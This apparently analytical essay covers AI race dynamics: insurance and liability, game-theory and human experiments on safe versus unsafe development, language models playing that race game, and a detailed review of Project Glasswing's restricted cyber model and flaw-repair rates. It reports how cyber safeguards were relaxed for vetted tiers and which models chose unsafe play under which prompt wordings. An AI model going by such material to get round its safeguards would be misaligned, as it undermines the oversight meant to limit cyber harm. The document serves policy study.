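Trout recommends requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. A single insurer would not have to underprice risk to keep customers. A developer would not be allowed to meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned. The proposal deserves some caution because Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the research.

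Insurance has the same limit as the collateral proposed in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, because no fund could pay for a global catastrophe. An insurer can still demand precautions against one, but it has little financial reason to care about losses beyond what it would have to pay.

### When customers pay for safety

For everyday failures, market pressure may achieve much of what liability is meant to achieve. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In its example, travel agencies use the model in a chatbot that may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies lose money when this happens, and both they and the supplier can pay for more safety training.

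Competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so part of its gain is profit that they lose. The supplier may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit of making its model safer for everyone. Tsoy obtains similar results when the supplier is also liable for accidents.

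In this model, minimum safety standards increase investment, but strict ones reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. The results apply to frequent, minor errors that extra training data can reduce, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The model also has only one supplier, so it does not cover a race between frontier developers. Competition improves safety here because the business that causes an accident also bears the loss, whereas a company that sells a hacking tool does not suffer in the same way when someone uses the tool against a hospital.

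### Rewards and penalties

A regulator that intervenes during a race may not know how dangerous the technology is. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) find in *To regulate or not* that this uncertainty affects whether it should intervene at all. In their model, an earlier version of the race that Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated on a network, unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones. In a short race, safe development is better for the group if the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/s, but developers choose it on their own only if that chance is above 1 − 1/(3s).

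If unsafe developers are twice as fast, regulation helps only when the risk of disaster is between 50% and 83%. At higher risks developers are already careful, and at lower risks developers as a group gain more from speed than they lose from disasters. Counting harm to people outside the race would lower the 50% threshold, so regulation would help over a wider range of risks. The 83% threshold would stay the same because developers would still respond only to their own losses.

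*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe developers can influence others. They can penalise an unsafe developer by reporting it or refusing to work with it, which slows both sides down. They can also reward a safe developer by sharing knowledge or staff, which speeds it up but sets them back somewhat. If the prize is large and penalties stop unsafe developers completely, safe behaviour wins in every case where regulation is needed.

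Penalties do damage when the risk is lower than people thought, because they suppress fast development that would have benefited the group. Rewards avoid this over-regulation, so they are the better choice while the risk is unknown. Penalties are suitable when people know early that the risk is high. However, rewards work partly by speeding up safe developers, which counts as a benefit in the model. If the developers are approaching a dangerous capability, the extra speed also leaves everyone else less time to prepare.

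Catching unsafe developers during the race may not deter them. In the 2019 model, a developer that is found out loses its earnings for that round. In one example of a short race, the final prize is worth 100 per round and product sales are worth 4, so the thresholds above do not depend on the chance of being found out. Fines on current products would therefore have little effect on a developer that expects to win a much larger prize. Detection does discourage unsafe work in a long race, where most of the money comes from sales along the way.

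### What faster detection is worth

Suppose a faulty AI product does $1 million of harm a day. The developer takes 60 days to detect the problem and another 14 to correct it, so the total harm is $74 million. Halving the detection delay saves $30 million, while halving the correction time saves $7 million. If the product instead causes a single irreversible loss of $74 million on its first day, faster detection would not reduce that loss.

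Early detection is worth more when harm grows. If the daily harm starts at $1 million and rises by 5% a day, the total after 74 days is about $720 million. Halving the detection delay reduces it to about $151 million.

Better detection also weakens the case for holding a product back. Say 60 more days of testing would catch half of such faults but cost users $12 million in lost benefits. If a faulty product does $74 million of harm, testing prevents $37 million of it on average, so it is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 32%. If faster detection has already cut the harm to $44 million, that threshold rises to 55%. When the harm is a single loss on the first day, faster detection doesn't reduce it, and the threshold stays at 32%. If that loss were $1 billion, the threshold would be 2.4%.

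Containment therefore limits damage only when the harm is gradual enough for a response to matter and visible enough for someone to notice. The harm must also be reversible, meaning that the developer can stop it and victims can recover what they lost before it stopped. Finding out how often AI harms meet these conditions, and how long detection takes, requires looking at actual incidents.

The threat of having to compensate victims makes a developer careful in advance only if victims can trace the harm to the developer and the developer can pay. The developer's expected bill is the chance that victims win compensation multiplied by the smaller of the harm and the developer's assets. If the harm is $74 million but the developer has only $20 million and victims win half the time, the expected bill is $10 million. The developer would then not spend $11 million to prevent the harm.

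These conditions can be applied to four kinds of harm:

| Harm | Gradual and visible? | Traceable? | Reversible? | Within the developer's means? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A travel chatbot gives wrong advice about refunds | Yes, customers complain | Yes | Yes, the agency can correct it and repay customers | Yes |
| Students lose skills by relying on AI | Gradual, but hard to see | Hardly, because schooling has many influences | Only in part | Unclear |
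| Criminals use a closed model to break into companies | Often, if the developer monitors use | Often, through account records | The developer can ban the users, but stolen secrets stay stolen | Depends on the scale |
| Criminals use an open-weight model to do the same | Victims may notice, but the developer cannot | Rarely | Nobody can withdraw the model | A small developer may be unable to pay |

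Competition makes some of these conditions harder to meet. A developer that expects to lose the market if it releases late may be willing to pay large damages for harm, and a rival beyond the reach of the courts may never have to pay any.

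## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

In the break-even example, a careful developer's entry increased total risk if its rival reacted strongly enough, but the strength of the reaction was an assumption. Researchers can observe such reactions by having people compete for money in simulated races.

### A race with a safe and an unsafe option

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The researchers matched them in pairs and told them that they represented two companies competing for technological supremacy. In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk. The rules were:

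- **Progress:** Safe adds 1 step and Unsafe adds 1.5.
- **Round earnings:** Two players who both choose Safe earn 1 point each, and two who both choose Unsafe earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- **End:** The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, there is a 20% chance after each round that it stops, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
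- **Prize:** The player with more progress wins 100 points, worth £2. Players who tie get 50 each.
- **Risk:** A player who wins or ties faces a random draw and loses all earnings from the race if it fails. The chance of failure is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers face no draw and keep their round earnings.

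Except in the 10% group, two players who always choose Safe can expect to earn far more than two who always choose Unsafe:

| Maximum risk | Expected points each, both always Safe | Expected points each, both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected players' risk preferences to affect their behavior, so they had each player choose between safer and riskier lotteries before the race. These choices did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

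The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its players chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans, for example, made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices was not statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for nationality, sex, age, risk preferences and the pairing of players.

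### What players responded to

After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 players. They chose these exploratory analyses after seeing data, which makes chance findings more likely.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, after adjusting for the player's own last choice and position in the race. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, that raises the chance of Unsafe from 50% to 70%. In a more detailed analysis that let the effect of each of these factors depend on the others, the chance rises to about 65% for a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the opponent. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

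The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to move the same player from a 50% chance of choosing it to 57%. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 5% of the time) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated pattern was reversed, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

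The researchers' preregistered statistical model gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe choices. In that model, the effect of the opponent's last choice is less than half as large, and neither imitation nor falling behind quite reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also did not randomly assign the opponents' choices, so these patterns do not prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

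### How a player who is behind comes to gamble

The rules give a trailing player good reason to gamble. Suppose the maximum risk is 60% and two players are about to start the fifth round. The leader chose Unsafe in the first round and Safe in the next three, and has 4.5 steps. The follower has always chosen Safe and has 4. If both know that this round is the last, their expected points are:

| Choices in the last round | Follower | Leader |
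|---|---|---|
| Both choose Safe | 4.6 | 93.6 |
| Follower Unsafe, leader Safe | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Follower Safe, leader Unsafe | 4.2 | 81.9 |
| Both choose Unsafe | 5.6 | 81.6 |

If the leader chooses Safe, the follower can catch up by choosing Unsafe. The follower would then get half the prize and 6 points in round earnings, with a 12% chance of losing everything (60% × 1/5). If the leader chooses Unsafe, the follower cannot catch up, but still earns slightly more by choosing Unsafe and runs no risk, because losers face no random draw. The follower should therefore choose Unsafe whatever the leader does.

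The leader would prefer Safe only if the follower also chose it. Since the leader can expect the follower to gamble, it does better by choosing Unsafe and staying ahead. The follower still loses, and the leader's chance of a failed draw rises from 12% to 24%. Both players would make these same choices at a maximum risk of 90%, which may help explain why the higher risk did not make people more careful.

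In the actual experiment, nobody knew which round would be the last, so a follower who put off catching up risked running out of time. But when the maximum risk was 90%, a player facing an opponent who always chose Unsafe could expect 16.6 points by staying half a step behind and only 6.8 by drawing level, because the risk did not apply to losers. In a real race, coming second would not protect a developer from a large-scale disaster.

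### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The team included both researchers from the human experiment. The paper describes the models as frontier systems, although several are small, inexpensive versions.

OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often, in 17% of the first five rounds. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 followed with 22% and Claude Opus 5 with 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human rate of 56%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranged from 73% to 83%.

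Individual models varied much less than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted play in the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people barely reacted to the risk level. The opponent's last choice best predicted a person's next choice. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most similar to people in this respect, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the players.

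Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races among three, four or five companies, using only the two OpenAI models:

| Model | Unsafe with three companies | With four | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither language model became steadily less careful as the number of companies grew. The payoffs and prompts also changed with the number of companies, so these races cannot settle whether more competitors increase the danger, a question on which formal models give conflicting results.

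In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% of the time when leading. But when prompts described a company's head as keen on risk, it chose Unsafe less often in last place (50%) than in the lead (63%). Pham and colleagues suspect this is because choosing Unsafe moves a company forward, so reckless players tend to end up in the lead. In the human data, the same effect may hide some of the influence of falling behind.

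The wording of the prompt affected the models' choices more than their position in the race did. Replacing the most cautious description of the company's head with the most risk-seeking one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time.

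These results are weak evidence of how company leaders would behave. Two models from the same company, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, differed by 37 percentage points in the two-player race, so a researcher's choice of model could change the result substantially. The results are more relevant to a developer that lets AI agents make decisions about speed and safety, because the developer's caution could then depend heavily on which model it used and how it worded the instructions.

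### Role-playing games

Earlier evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Four teams represent two countries and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses what AI research to pursue and takes up to two policy actions that it devises itself, without knowing what the others will do that turn.

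Players repeatedly made international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity was often critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The facilitators concluded that races were destabilising and that countries needed to cooperate to avoid catastrophe.

This is much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. It consists of the reflections of three senior facilitators, and no comparison group played without a race. The designers also built the game around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so players may have behaved as the scenario encouraged. However, players in Intelligence Rising could negotiate and try to prevent a catastrophe for everyone, neither of which was possible in the two-player experiment.

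### How a follower may react to a visible lead

The experiments suggest that a visible lead could make a close follower less careful, although the evidence is tentative. A developer that preempts may hope that its lead will discourage rivals instead.

How much risk a follower takes probably depends on the size of the leader's advantage. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a winner-take-all contest. In the model, a follower that is close behind takes risks even when they are unlikely to succeed, but drops out once the leader is far enough ahead. The model of two states by Emery-Xu and colleagues has a similar result. With Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 nearly tied, a follower might take such risks.

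The human experiment could not show whether a large lead makes followers give up, because players could not drop out. Players too far behind to catch up could also choose Unsafe without risk.

How the leader behaves may matter more than how far ahead it is. In the detailed analysis of the human data, when a player had just chosen Safe, an opponent's last choice being Unsafe had about the same effect as being two steps behind an opponent who had chosen Safe. A two-step gap takes four rounds to open when one player chooses Unsafe and the other Safe. A leader that visibly kept up its precautions might therefore reassure a follower more than the lead alarmed the follower.

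But the game had no careful leaders of this kind, because a player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent. A real developer can also lead because it has better researchers or more computing power.

### Testing whether racing can protect others

The main limitation of the two-player experiment is that a failed draw harmed only the winner, who lost everything, so players could not race to protect others. In Gan's model, by contrast, each laboratory's speed also endangers its rivals. If others shared the harm, players might take more risks or become more careful. They might also race harder to stop a reckless opponent from winning, a motive Tan calls benevolent preemption.

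An experiment could test this by changing the game in several ways:

- A failed draw would also take money from bystanders who had no part in the race. Other groups would play with private risk for comparison.
- Researchers would assign head starts at random and reveal them to only some followers. This would separate the effect of a visible lead from the effect of the leader's past recklessness.
- A newcomer would see how two players had behaved and say whether it wanted to join them or take a fixed payment. If it joined and won, it could spend part of its prize on halving the bystanders' losses.
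- Among the newcomers who wanted to join, researchers would let a random half do so. This would allow a fair comparison of races with and without a willing entrant.

If newcomers wanted to join more often when bystanders were at risk, especially after seeing reckless players, that would suggest they wanted to protect people. Researchers could test whether they succeeded by comparing bystanders' average losses in races that newcomers joined with losses in races that researchers kept them out of. Even well-meaning newcomers could increase those losses if the original players responded by choosing Unsafe more often.

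Such an experiment would need more participants than the original. The difference in Unsafe choices between the 10% and 60% groups was about a third of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large, researchers would need about 136 independent participants in each group. They would need more in practice because people in the same race influence each other.

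## Project Glasswing and the attempt to fix software before rivals could attack it

In the simulated races, no player could use a lead to protect other people. Anthropic tried to use its lead this way in April 2026, when it gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The company expected other developers to build similar models soon, and feared that some would release them without safeguards.

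The project's value depends on how long the lead lasted, how many repairs reached users in that time, and how many of the flaws attackers would have found on their own.

### Who could use the model

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners: the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, which they could use to scan their own code and open-source software. Google builds competing frontier models, so Anthropic was giving a direct rival access to its tool to help secure the software that Google maintains.

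Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, but the project had reached about 200.

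The White House had urged Anthropic not to widen access further, on national security grounds, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. There was also a dispute about what partners could tell outsiders. Quartz (2026) reports that US congressman Josh Gottheimer argued in May that no contract should stop a partner from warning others about urgent risks. A partner barred from giving such warnings could fix its own copy of shared code while everyone else's copy stayed open to attack.

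In October Anthropic moved the partners into a broader scheme with three levels of access for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cyber work. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of these levels on 50 tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users and 46 for teams at the lowest level. At the middle level they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards. Attackers who passed the vetting for the middle level would therefore have gained the model's full ability on these tasks.

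### How long the lead lasted

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. OpenAI released one, GPT-5.5, about a month later. AISI, the British testing institute, ran both models through its simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Axios reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, a difference too small to rank them. GPT-5.5 did better on a range of shorter tasks.

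Developers need months to train and test a model of this kind, so OpenAI had almost certainly begun work on GPT-5.5 long before the April announcement. Glasswing is therefore very unlikely to have caused that model's abilities, though it may have affected later ones.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was therefore very short, but defenders kept a lead over attackers because OpenAI also restricted access. It put strict safeguards on the public versions of its models and gave vetted defenders less restricted ones through a programme called Trusted Access. It signed up federal agencies, state and local governments, and allied countries. In May it added a version of GPT-5.5 built for cybersecurity research, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). CX Today reports that banks without access to Mythos Preview could use this version.

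The length of the lead depends on which event ends it:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 comes close to Mythos Preview in AISI's simulated attack | About a month later | 1 month |
| Anthropic puts a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards | 9 June | 2 months |
| Z.ai releases the weights of GLM-5.3 | Late August | 4½ months |
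| The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro come out | November | 7 months |

Everpure's *Anthropic Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos and Fable 5* gives the June date. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Fable 5 made the model widely available while blocking cyber work that could be used for both attack and defence. Its release therefore ended defenders' lead only over attackers who could get around the safeguards.

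Open-weight models ended the defenders' head start over everyone else. GLM-5.3 fell somewhat short of Mythos Preview, but Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos Preview's successor, Claude Mythos 5. An open-weight model therefore reached the level of Mythos Preview between late August and November, which gave defenders roughly five to seven months.

Anthropic itself had more time, having first scanned open-source software with an early version of Mythos Preview in February, according to Anthropic (2026). The company released Claude Opus 4.6 the same month, and the model had already found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Attackers could therefore search for flaws with a public model before Glasswing began. Mythos Preview found more flaws and was better at turning them into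 complete attacks.

The Casualty Actuarial Society notes that AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. The dates in the table apply to weakly defended networks, and a bank with good defences may have had more time.

### How many flaws maintainers repaired

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. In October, Anthropic reported that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July, according to The Hacker News. Of these and another 5,500 from open-source scans, more than 33,000 were serious. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of only some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The published totals don't include how many of these flaws the partners repaired, so they can't show how much safer the partners' software became.

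Anthropic has published more about open-source software. It or an outside security firm reports a flaw to the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, and they write the repair. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the figures for 22 May soon after they appeared, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November:

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
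|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired share of reported flaws | 6.1% | 12.4% |

The widely quoted repair rate of 6% for May is therefore correct, but it looks worse than it was because it was measured so early. If a company reports 100 flaws a week and maintainers repair each one exactly ten weeks later, then after twelve weeks they have repaired 200 of 1,200, or 17%, although they are on schedule to repair them all. Many of Anthropic's reports in May were only weeks old, and by convention maintainers have 90 days before the finder publishes the details. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives this as one reason for the low rate. It adds that Anthropic may have missed some repairs because maintainers do not always announce them.

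By November, the age of the reports explained much less of the lack of repairs. Even if all 629 repairs had been for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, 61% of those flaws would still have had no known repair more than five months later. The real share may be a little lower, because Anthropic has since found that many of its reports were duplicates. But most of the repairs were probably for flaws reported later, which would make the share higher.

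The repair rate for serious flaws was better in May, at 75 of 530 (14%). Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average. Such averages usually include only finished repairs, so they leave out the flaws that are taking longest.

Some of the reports were also wrong. Outside firms checked 6,376 findings and confirmed 94% as real, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had judged 25 of them by early November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that 19 of those 25 were not security flaws and that Stenberg had confirmed the other six as minor. If unchecked reports were wrong that often everywhere, maintainers would have repaired about 24% of the real flaws rather than 12%. Curl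 is only one of 680 projects and a poor basis for generalizing, but the share of real flaws repaired is probably above 12%.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, reports a much lower figure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September. Anthropic discloses each finding there in stages, which may explain part of the difference from its own total of 629. VulnCheck also compares the 217 with all 37,966 possible flaws, but most of those are a model's unchecked guesses, which no maintainer has seen. The comparison therefore reflects the backlog more than maintainers' willingness to make repairs.

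### Why finding flaws was the easy part

The model found flaws far faster than people could check them. By October, Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Maintainers also needed more time to design repairs, and some had asked Anthropic in May to slow down its reports.

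Anthropic responded in October with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them. This removes the delay at Anthropic but leaves maintainers to sort real flaws from false ones. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that reports already overwhelm many projects and recommends the service only to those that can keep up.

Organisations that repaired their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on a weaker public model, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies had paid engineers and did not have to persuade anyone else to act. The contrast suggests that extra staff for open-source projects would have prevented more harm than a stronger model.

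Anthropic has spent more on repairs since then, including a $35 million fund announced in August. The fund pays for use of Claude, but there are too few people who can judge reports and test repairs. AI can also write repairs, but The Hacker News cites research showing that these can introduce new flaws, so people still have to review them. Six months after the launch, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

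### Getting repairs onto users' machines

Anthropic counts a flaw as repaired when the maintainers release a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it. Installation is often slow. In data on 1,293 companies, 86% to 97% of the serious flaws still open were at least 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). Counting only open flaws exaggerates the typical delay, because it leaves out those that companies fixed quickly. But companies are slow even when they know that attackers are active. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports a study by the telecommunications company Verizon of flaws on a US government list of those already used in attacks. Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the ones found on their systems.

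These delays use up much of a lead of five to seven months. If maintainers repair a flaw two weeks after the report and users take three months to install the repair, Anthropic had to send the report by about mid-May for users to be safe before GLM-5.3 came out in late August. It had sent fewer than a third of its 5,087 reports by 22 May, so on these assumptions most came too late. If the lead instead ended with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the deadline was about the end of July.

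Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on Firefox from published fixes that had not yet reached users. Firefox should be one of the easiest programs to protect, since its maker repairs flaws quickly and the browser can update itself. Software in hospitals or water plants usually changes much more slowly.

### Schneier's criticism

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project a fantastic public relations move and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. He also found it strange that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details.

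One reader replied that Schneier lacked the data too, and so could not know that the model was no better. The public evidence partly supports both sides. Other models could also find flaws, and Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Vidoc Security Lab reproduced findings with publicly available ones. Reproducing a finding is easier than making it, however, because the searcher may already know where to look. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of Firefox, though it may also have searched harder. And no model before Mythos Preview had finished AISI's simulated attack. Schneier therefore went too far in denying that the model was better, but its advantage was a matter of degree, and OpenAI caught up within weeks.

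Other readers guessed that maintainers were overloaded, and Anthropic also gives this explanation for the missing repairs. In June, it was also reasonable to point out that most of the reports were new. The November figures are harder to excuse, and Schneier's doubts on this point have held up fairly well.

Secrecy is partly unavoidable, because a description of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. As a compromise, Anthropic publishes a ledger containing a hash for each finding, which is a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that the two match. This prevents the company from inventing or rewriting findings afterwards. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94% confirmation rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers may decide not to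 fix, so it does not measure how many findings mattered. The partners' 129,000 flaws have no public ledger, so outsiders can't verify that number.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Fixing a flaw can prevent an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. The benefit of a fix therefore depends on the rate of rediscovery, which is how often a second party independently finds the same flaw.

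The best-known estimate of how often outsiders rediscover secret software flaws predates AI that could find them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (RAND, 2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 flaws that their finders had kept secret. Over a year, outsiders found and published about 5.7% of such a collection. On average, a flaw stayed out of public view for almost seven years. The estimate misses flaws that someone else also found and kept secret, so the true rediscovery rate was higher.

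At that rate, outsiders would find 57 of every 1,000 secret flaws within a year, and repairing the other 943 would have brought no benefit in that time. AI models may search in more similar ways than people do, since developers train them on similar data and point them at the same popular programs. If a rival's model found half of the same flaws, repairing 1,000 would remove 500 that attackers could soon have used, almost nine times as many as the 57. Keeping flaws secret would also become much less useful, because someone else would be likely to find each one left unrepaired.

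The overlap between two searches also indicates how many flaws remain. Suppose one model finds 100 flaws in a program, another finds 80, and 40 are the same. The second model found 40% of the first model's flaws, so if the searches are independent, its 80 are about 40% of all the flaws in the program, or 200 in total. Repairing the first model's 100 would then remove half of them. If only four were the same, the total would be about 2,000, and repairing 100 would leave attackers with 95% of what they started with. (Searchers tend to find the same easy flaws first, so this method usually underestimates the total.)

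Nobody has published such a comparison for the models of 2026. VulnCheck found several repairs in the ledger that predate Anthropic's report, and one case in which a company called AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. Defenders are therefore rediscovering some of the same flaws, so some repairs would have happened without Glasswing. The number of duplicates in the ledger also jumped, from two in September to 1,670 in November. Anthropic uses that label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug, so the jump is not evidence that others were finding the flaws first, although VulnCheck later cited it as a sign of this.

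Anthropic could estimate the rate from its backlog. The hashes prove what it had found by a given date, so it could count how many of the waiting flaws other people report or exploit before it gets to them.

### Weaknesses that one update cannot repair

The cryptography findings of December 2026 are a harder test of pre-emption. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to those findings, whereas in Glasswing Anthropic restricted a model and sent the model's findings to people who could act on them.

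They had good reason to treat the two cases differently. A program usually has a maintainer who can fix a flaw for everyone. A weak cryptographic method can be part of thousands of products from different makers, and two computers can switch to a replacement only when both support it. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong and employ many engineers, expect to finish replacing their own cryptography only in the first half of 2027. Other organisations will probably take longer, so a lead of five to seven months would protect few of them. If the weakness lets attackers read encrypted messages, replacing the method would not protect messages they have already recorded.

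Because cryptography takes so long to replace, rediscovery is also a greater danger. Restricting the findings gains time only until another developer finds the same weaknesses. Pre-emption worked best in Glasswing where one organisation could find a flaw, repair it and deliver the repair by itself, which almost nobody can do with cryptography.

### The missing comparison

Glasswing had no control group, so nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview normally or never built it. The project therefore can't show whether total risk went up or down. But one clear case is enough to show that a developer can hold back a dangerous model, that a close rival may do the same, and that finding flaws quickly does not mean repairing them quickly.

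VulnCheck linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had used only two of them. The repairs may have come in time, attackers may not have discovered the flaws yet, or the flaws may have been of little use to them. Attackers ignore most published flaws in any year, so a low number would be unsurprising even if the project had achieved nothing.

Comparing partners with other organisations would not settle the matter either, because Anthropic chose partners whose software was important, and the rest could use public models or OpenAI's programme. Epoch AI found a spike in serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations, several of them Glasswing partners. It attributes part of the rise to flaws becoming easier to find, but notes that there may be other causes. Publishing more flaws can also make software safer if each one comes with a repair, or help attackers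 if users do not install the repairs.

The lead has so far prevented no harm from the thousands of open-source flaws that Anthropic found but maintainers have not repaired. The case that it prevented harm is strongest for software like Firefox, where a well-staffed maker repaired hundreds of flaws months before anyone could download a comparable model. The amount of harm prevented depends on how many of those flaws an attacker would have found, which nobody has measured.

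## How quickly harm from AI systems has been found and stopped

Unlike Glasswing, which relied on a head start, containment relies on someone noticing harm and being able to stop it. Since April 2025, developers have repeatedly had to notice and stop harm, both in widely used products and in models they had not yet released. The dates of these cases show how long each harm lasted and which part of the response took longest.

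### Harm from released products

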